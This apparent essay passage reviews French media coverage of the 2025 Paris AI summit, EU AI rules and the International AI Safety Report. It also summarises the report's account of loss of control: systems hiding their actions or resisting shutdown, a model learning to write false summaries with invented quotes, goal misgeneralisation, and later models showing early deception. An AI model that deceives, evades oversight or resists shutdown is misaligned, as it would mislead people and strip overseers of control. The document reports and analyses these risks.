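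A third Le Monde article appeared in English as "The Paris AI Summit, a challenge in a fragmented world". The headline attributes the difficulty to the state of the world rather than to anything France had done. illuminem's summary of the article mentions that the United States contested Europe's regulatory ambitions. But the article presented the summit as still to come or under way, so it cannot show whom Le Monde blamed for the refusals to sign.

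The fullest defence of regulation in Le Monde that week came from an outside contributor, Mazzucato, in her tribune of 10 February. She rejected the choice between regulation and innovation on which Vance would base his argument the next day. She argued that governments shape markets whether they mean to or not, and should set the incentives before a few companies settle how AI makes money. She worried that governments were losing the ability to do so, because higher private salaries and decades of outsourcing to consultants had drained the state of expertise. She asked what would happen once only five private groups had the technical knowledge. She also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of concealing their training data, their safeguards and the harm their products caused. Von der Leyen and other European leaders hoped that AI would revive productivity, but Mazzucato warned them that without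 strong regulators, new inequalities would thwart growth.

Her argument counters Vance's claim that rules deter innovators, but not his complaint about compliance costs for small companies. The disclosure rules she proposed would add to those costs unless they applied only to the largest platforms.

### European rules after the summit

On the day of Vance's speech, the European Commission adopted its work programme for 2025, in which it announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The Commission must have drafted the programme before Vance spoke, so his speech probably did not prompt the withdrawal. American pressure continued, and Velliet (2026), in a study for Ifri, described the Trump administration's systematic campaign to deregulate technology. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing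 the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models went ahead. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. When EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin in November 2026, the headline of Euronews' *Sommet IA de Dublin* (2026) still described them as trying to catch up with the United States and China while protecting their citizens. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month.

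## The safety report and the complaint that safety was sidelined

Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025) published the *International AI Safety Report* on 29 January, twelve days before the summit opened. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work. The governments at the Bletchley Park summit had agreed to support it, and an interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. According to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), a notice from the Quebec institute Bengio founded, the report was modelled on the United Nations climate panel.

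### What the experts wrote

Ninety-six experts contributed to the report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The British government provided staff and support but left the content to the scientists, who reviewed the evidence and recommended no policies. Guillaume Avrin, of France's national AI coordination office, sat on the panel. Clara Chappaz, the French digital minister, and her British counterpart, Peter Kyle, wrote in a joint foreword that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety".

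The experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes:

- Malicious use: fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions: unreliable answers, bias and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: job losses, a widening gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

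Some of these harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, were already well established, while the evidence for others was newer. When tested on planning how to produce biological weapons, an AI system sometimes did better than human experts with internet access, and one company raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium.

The experts used "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people had no clear way to regain control. It could be passive, if people delegated decisions to systems too fast or opaque to check, or trusted systems so much that they stopped checking. It could also be active, if a system hid what it was doing or made itself hard to shut down. Active loss of control would require a system that could undermine oversight and did so. The experts agreed that the systems of the time lacked this ability.

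A future system might use such an ability because someone told it to, or because its training had given it aims that its developers did not intend. The experts described small examples of unintended aims. In one study, people with little time rated a model's summaries of texts, and the model learned to write false but convincing summaries, some with invented quotations. In another, researchers rewarded a program for picking up a coin that was at first always in the same place in a video game. The program learned to go to that place, and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

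A mathematical argument also holds that a capable system with the wrong goals would tend to evade oversight, because most goals are easier to reach without an overseer who might interfere. The experts pointed out that some key models behind this argument wrongly treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely. The models also rely on the notion of a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly.

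The experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was within the next several years. Some thought it implausible and some thought it likely, while others thought it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so great. Some of them took human extinction seriously as a possible outcome, but researchers had described the path to it only "in broad strokes". Governments therefore face what the experts called an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to act.

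### Bengio and Russell in Paris

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on Thursday 6 February. Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". He feared that people might lose control of systems driven by "their own will to survive", and called for stricter international regulation and much more safety research. He said his greatest fear was that "humanity could disappear within 10 years".

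This was much stronger than the report, in which he and his colleagues had set no date for extinction and had warned against reading human-like thought into words such as "scheming". They had also stated that the report did not represent the chair's views. A photo caption in Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) confuses the two by attributing Bengio's call for tighter regulation to the report.

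The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a researchers' organisation, also met in Paris that week. AFP interviewed its co-director Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025). He wanted developers to guarantee that their systems would not cause mass harm, particularly as AI was increasingly likely to be built into weapons. He called it "unfortunate" that Google had just appeared to drop its promise not to work on AI for weapons and surveillance.

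On 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, Bengio presented the report again at a conference on testing AI systems. The French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) organised the conference with partners including Microsoft.

### Le Monde's article of 3 February

Larousserie and Six's long article in Le Monde, "How far will artificial intelligence go?", came out three days before Bengio's talk. In their introduction, they called Bengio a respected figure and listed the report's three classes of risk, without examples. They returned to the report at the end of a passage on agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Agents could book a train or update a diary, but the journalists also called them a key part of the dangerous scenarios. Because agents act autonomously and can interact with the web and other machines, people feared losing control of them.

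The journalists added that, according to the report, recent advances including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had strengthened these fears. This is true of o1, in which testers had found early forms of some of the relevant abilities. But R1 came out after the experts had finished writing, and Bengio mentioned it in a late note as evidence that the cost of running such models was falling. Larousserie and Six did not mention that experts agreed existing systems could not escape control but disagreed about future ones. Readers would have learned that experts were worried, but not how many were or how much.

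The report gets about five sentences in all, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and François Chollet, a French engineer formerly at Google, get most of five paragraphs. LeCun had told an audience in Geneva not to work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and expected them to go out of fashion within five years. Chollet thought these models lacked the capacity for abstraction, and both men were working on alternatives.

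Neither man discusses safety in the article. If their doubts are justified, an early loss of control is less likely, since a system would probably need to plan well to evade oversight. The doubts have little bearing on malicious use, because a model need not match human intelligence to help someone commit fraud. The experts and the sceptics also overlapped. Gaël Varoquaux, whom Larousserie and Six quoted criticising the race for bigger models, was one of the report's senior advisers, though they did not mention his role.

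The article's test scores are now out of date. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet devised to measure abstraction, o1 had scored 20 to 30 percent, R1 15 percent and OpenAI's unreleased o3 88 percent. People could exceed 95 percent, and the test's organisers had announced that harder exercises would follow within weeks.

Larousserie and Six presented o3's result as a feat that had not changed Chollet's mind. Bengio had drawn a different lesson from it in his late note. He wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought such a breakthrough out of reach, and he asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since he and his colleagues had assessed the risks.

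Le Monde had already published an op-ed by fourteen specialists, including Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, during the negotiations on the AI Act. In *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, they called the race to develop generative AI reckless in many respects and wanted the law to cover generative AI explicitly. It is unclear how Le Figaro, Les Echos and Libération covered the safety report in February 2025, or whether they interviewed Bengio, Russell or campaigners, but this doesn't show that they ignored the subject.

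### What safety advocates wanted, and the organisers' reply

Bengio wanted governments to intervene, and Russell wanted guarantees before companies released dangerous systems. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, sent the organisers recommendations in November 2024. It had advised the hosts of the earlier summits on how to strengthen AI safety and intended to do the same in Paris.

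In a statement on the summit's last day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". According to *AI Summit*, an undated company blog post, Amodei and Bengio both believed that the promise of quick profits had taken over the agenda. The post quotes neither man on this point, so the wording may not be theirs.

The organisers replied that the earlier summits had been too narrow and too focused on catastrophe. In a memo on the summit, the French Foreign Ministry put "the most extreme risks" alongside abuses already visible, such as deepfakes, fraud and the theft of personal data, and called for ambitious international action on all of them. The ministry's examples were all of visible abuses. It said that generative AI had contributed to $12 billion of fraud in 2023 and that a deepfake had cost a company in Hong Kong $26 million.

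This is a fair criticism of the Bletchley Park summit, but less so of the report that came out of it, because most of the thirteen risks in the report are social, economic or already familiar. The Paris summit could also have covered more subjects and kept catastrophic risk as one of them, but governments signed a declaration with no mention of loss of control.

Parliament heard mainly from the organisers' side. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères*, the record of a round table on the summit, lists three guests: Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot, an executive from Google France and an adviser at the foreign ministry.

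On the summit's last day, Cafetech wrote that the official aim was international action in the public interest, but that in practice the Élysée had staged a vast operation to promote France. If so, safety was sidelined more because of investment announcements than because of any considered view about catastrophic risk.

### A different objection

Other critics thought the summit had neglected surveillance, work and the environment. On 7 February, French organisations launched Hiatus, a coalition to resist the mass deployment of AI. In its manifesto, *Pour résister à l'IA et son monde !* (2025), the coalition accused the government of subordinating public policy to the technology industry and rejected the idea that the spread of AI was inevitable.

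After the summit, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that had initiated the coalition, published *AI Action Summit: Accelerating, whatever the cost*, which objected to three kinds of acceleration. Ministers were bringing AI into health, education, the armed forces and the national employment agency, mainly to cut costs, the group argued. Public and private money was pouring into data centres just after parliament had passed what the group called the most austere budget in 25 years. The group also said that Macron and von der Leyen seemed ready to weaken an AI Act that was already full of exceptions.

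The group also disputed that Mistral guaranteed French sovereignty, since the company's shareholders included the American investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who supported Trump. It wrote that the growth of data centres in Marseille had delayed the electrification of the docks, so cruise ships continued to pollute the Saint-Antoine district. A bill before the National Assembly would make it easier to get round local planning and environmental rules.

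La Quadrature du Net did not mention loss of control or extinction. Like Bengio, it distrusted the AI race and deregulation, and several of the subjects it raised were among the report's systemic risks. They differed more on remedies. Bengio wanted governments to make AI safe enough for people to enjoy its benefits, while the coalition wanted to stop its general deployment.

In five articles it published between 3 and 10 February, Le Monde quoted critics concerned with work, education and the environment more often than it quoted safety advocates. Rodier and Thomas quoted a union official and an adviser to works councils. Violaine Morin (8 February) interviewed teachers worried about cheating with ChatGPT, one of whom called it "formidable" at writing philosophy essays. Piquard cited The Shift Project on electricity, and Mazzucato devoted an op-ed to market power. Only Larousserie and Six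 discussed catastrophic risk, and they summarised Bengio's report without interviewing him. None of the five articles quotes La Quadrature du Net. Five articles are too few to establish the paper's general practice, but the pattern is unsurprising, because teachers and union officials could describe things that were already happening to Le Monde's readers.

### French coverage in 2025 and 2026

On 18 October 2025, Libération gave two pages to an interview with the philosopher Éric Sadin, a critic of AI. In the introduction, Libération (2025) called his new book a powerful critique but noted that some people considered him a prophet of doom. Sadin described a cultural catastrophe in which generative AI produced a dead, uniform language that would surround people and shape their thinking, and companies would use it to steer them towards purchases. This partly resembles passive loss of control,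 since people gradually give up their own judgement, but he was not predicting that machines would resist being switched off.

Bengio reached a large French audience on 25 January 2026, in a 71-minute interview with the online journalist HugoDécrypte. According to an English summary, Stellar Moments' *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he explained why it might not be possible simply to unplug a dangerous system. The second edition of his report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared in February. It has the same three classes of risk and a section on loss of control, but no longer has separate sections on the environment, privacy and copyright, so it has less in common with La Quadrature du Net's concerns than the first edition did. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Some advanced models had since shown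 early signs of deception and of awareness of their situation.

The complaint about Paris had become a complaint about the series of summits by the time the next one took place in New Delhi that month, with delegations from more than 80 countries. Russell told AFP there that technology executives were in an arms race that could wipe out humanity, as Forster reported in *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. The governments organised their final declaration around seven "chakras", or pillars, one of them on safe AI. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French think tank on major AI risks, headlined its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI").

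French-language outlets returned to the subject in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies backed a slowdown, as Axios recalled in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). On 9 September, a former Anthropic researcher warned of catastrophe in Euronews' *Un pari sur nos vies* (2026). Five days later, Euronews reported in the headline of *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) that the companies themselves were calling for restraint. Rochefort (2026) considered what a catastrophe would look like in practice in *IA hors de contrôle*, written for the technology site Clubic. When promoting the article on social media, Clubic suggested that loss of control might resemble gradual dependence more than an uprising, which is close to what Bengio's experts had called passive loss of control.

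Critics on the left now disagreed about human extinction. The activist site Contre Attaque treated it as a near-term danger in the standfirst of *Fin du monde* (2026) and blamed "a handful of tech oligarchs" who answered to nobody. On 1 October, NVO, the magazine of the CGT union, published *Pourquoi l'IA ne va pas tous nous tuer d'ici 10 ans* (2026). Its standfirst describes the danger as a belief that researchers have tirelessly refuted and that helps technology companies influence regulation. Companies may well benefit from such talk, but researchers had not refuted the danger. The experts behind the 2025 report, most of whom did not work for AI companies, were divided on it.

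Two days later the technology site Numerama republished an article from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. According to the summary of Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), a powerful AI might pursue its goals at the expense of human survival or help someone make biological weapons, but the most credible dangers are perhaps unemployment, disinformation and social division.

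These articles show that the French-language technology, union and activist press had come to debate extinction as an ordinary subject. None of them appeared in Le Monde, Le Figaro, Les Echos or Libération, so they do not show whether those newspapers had changed their approach.
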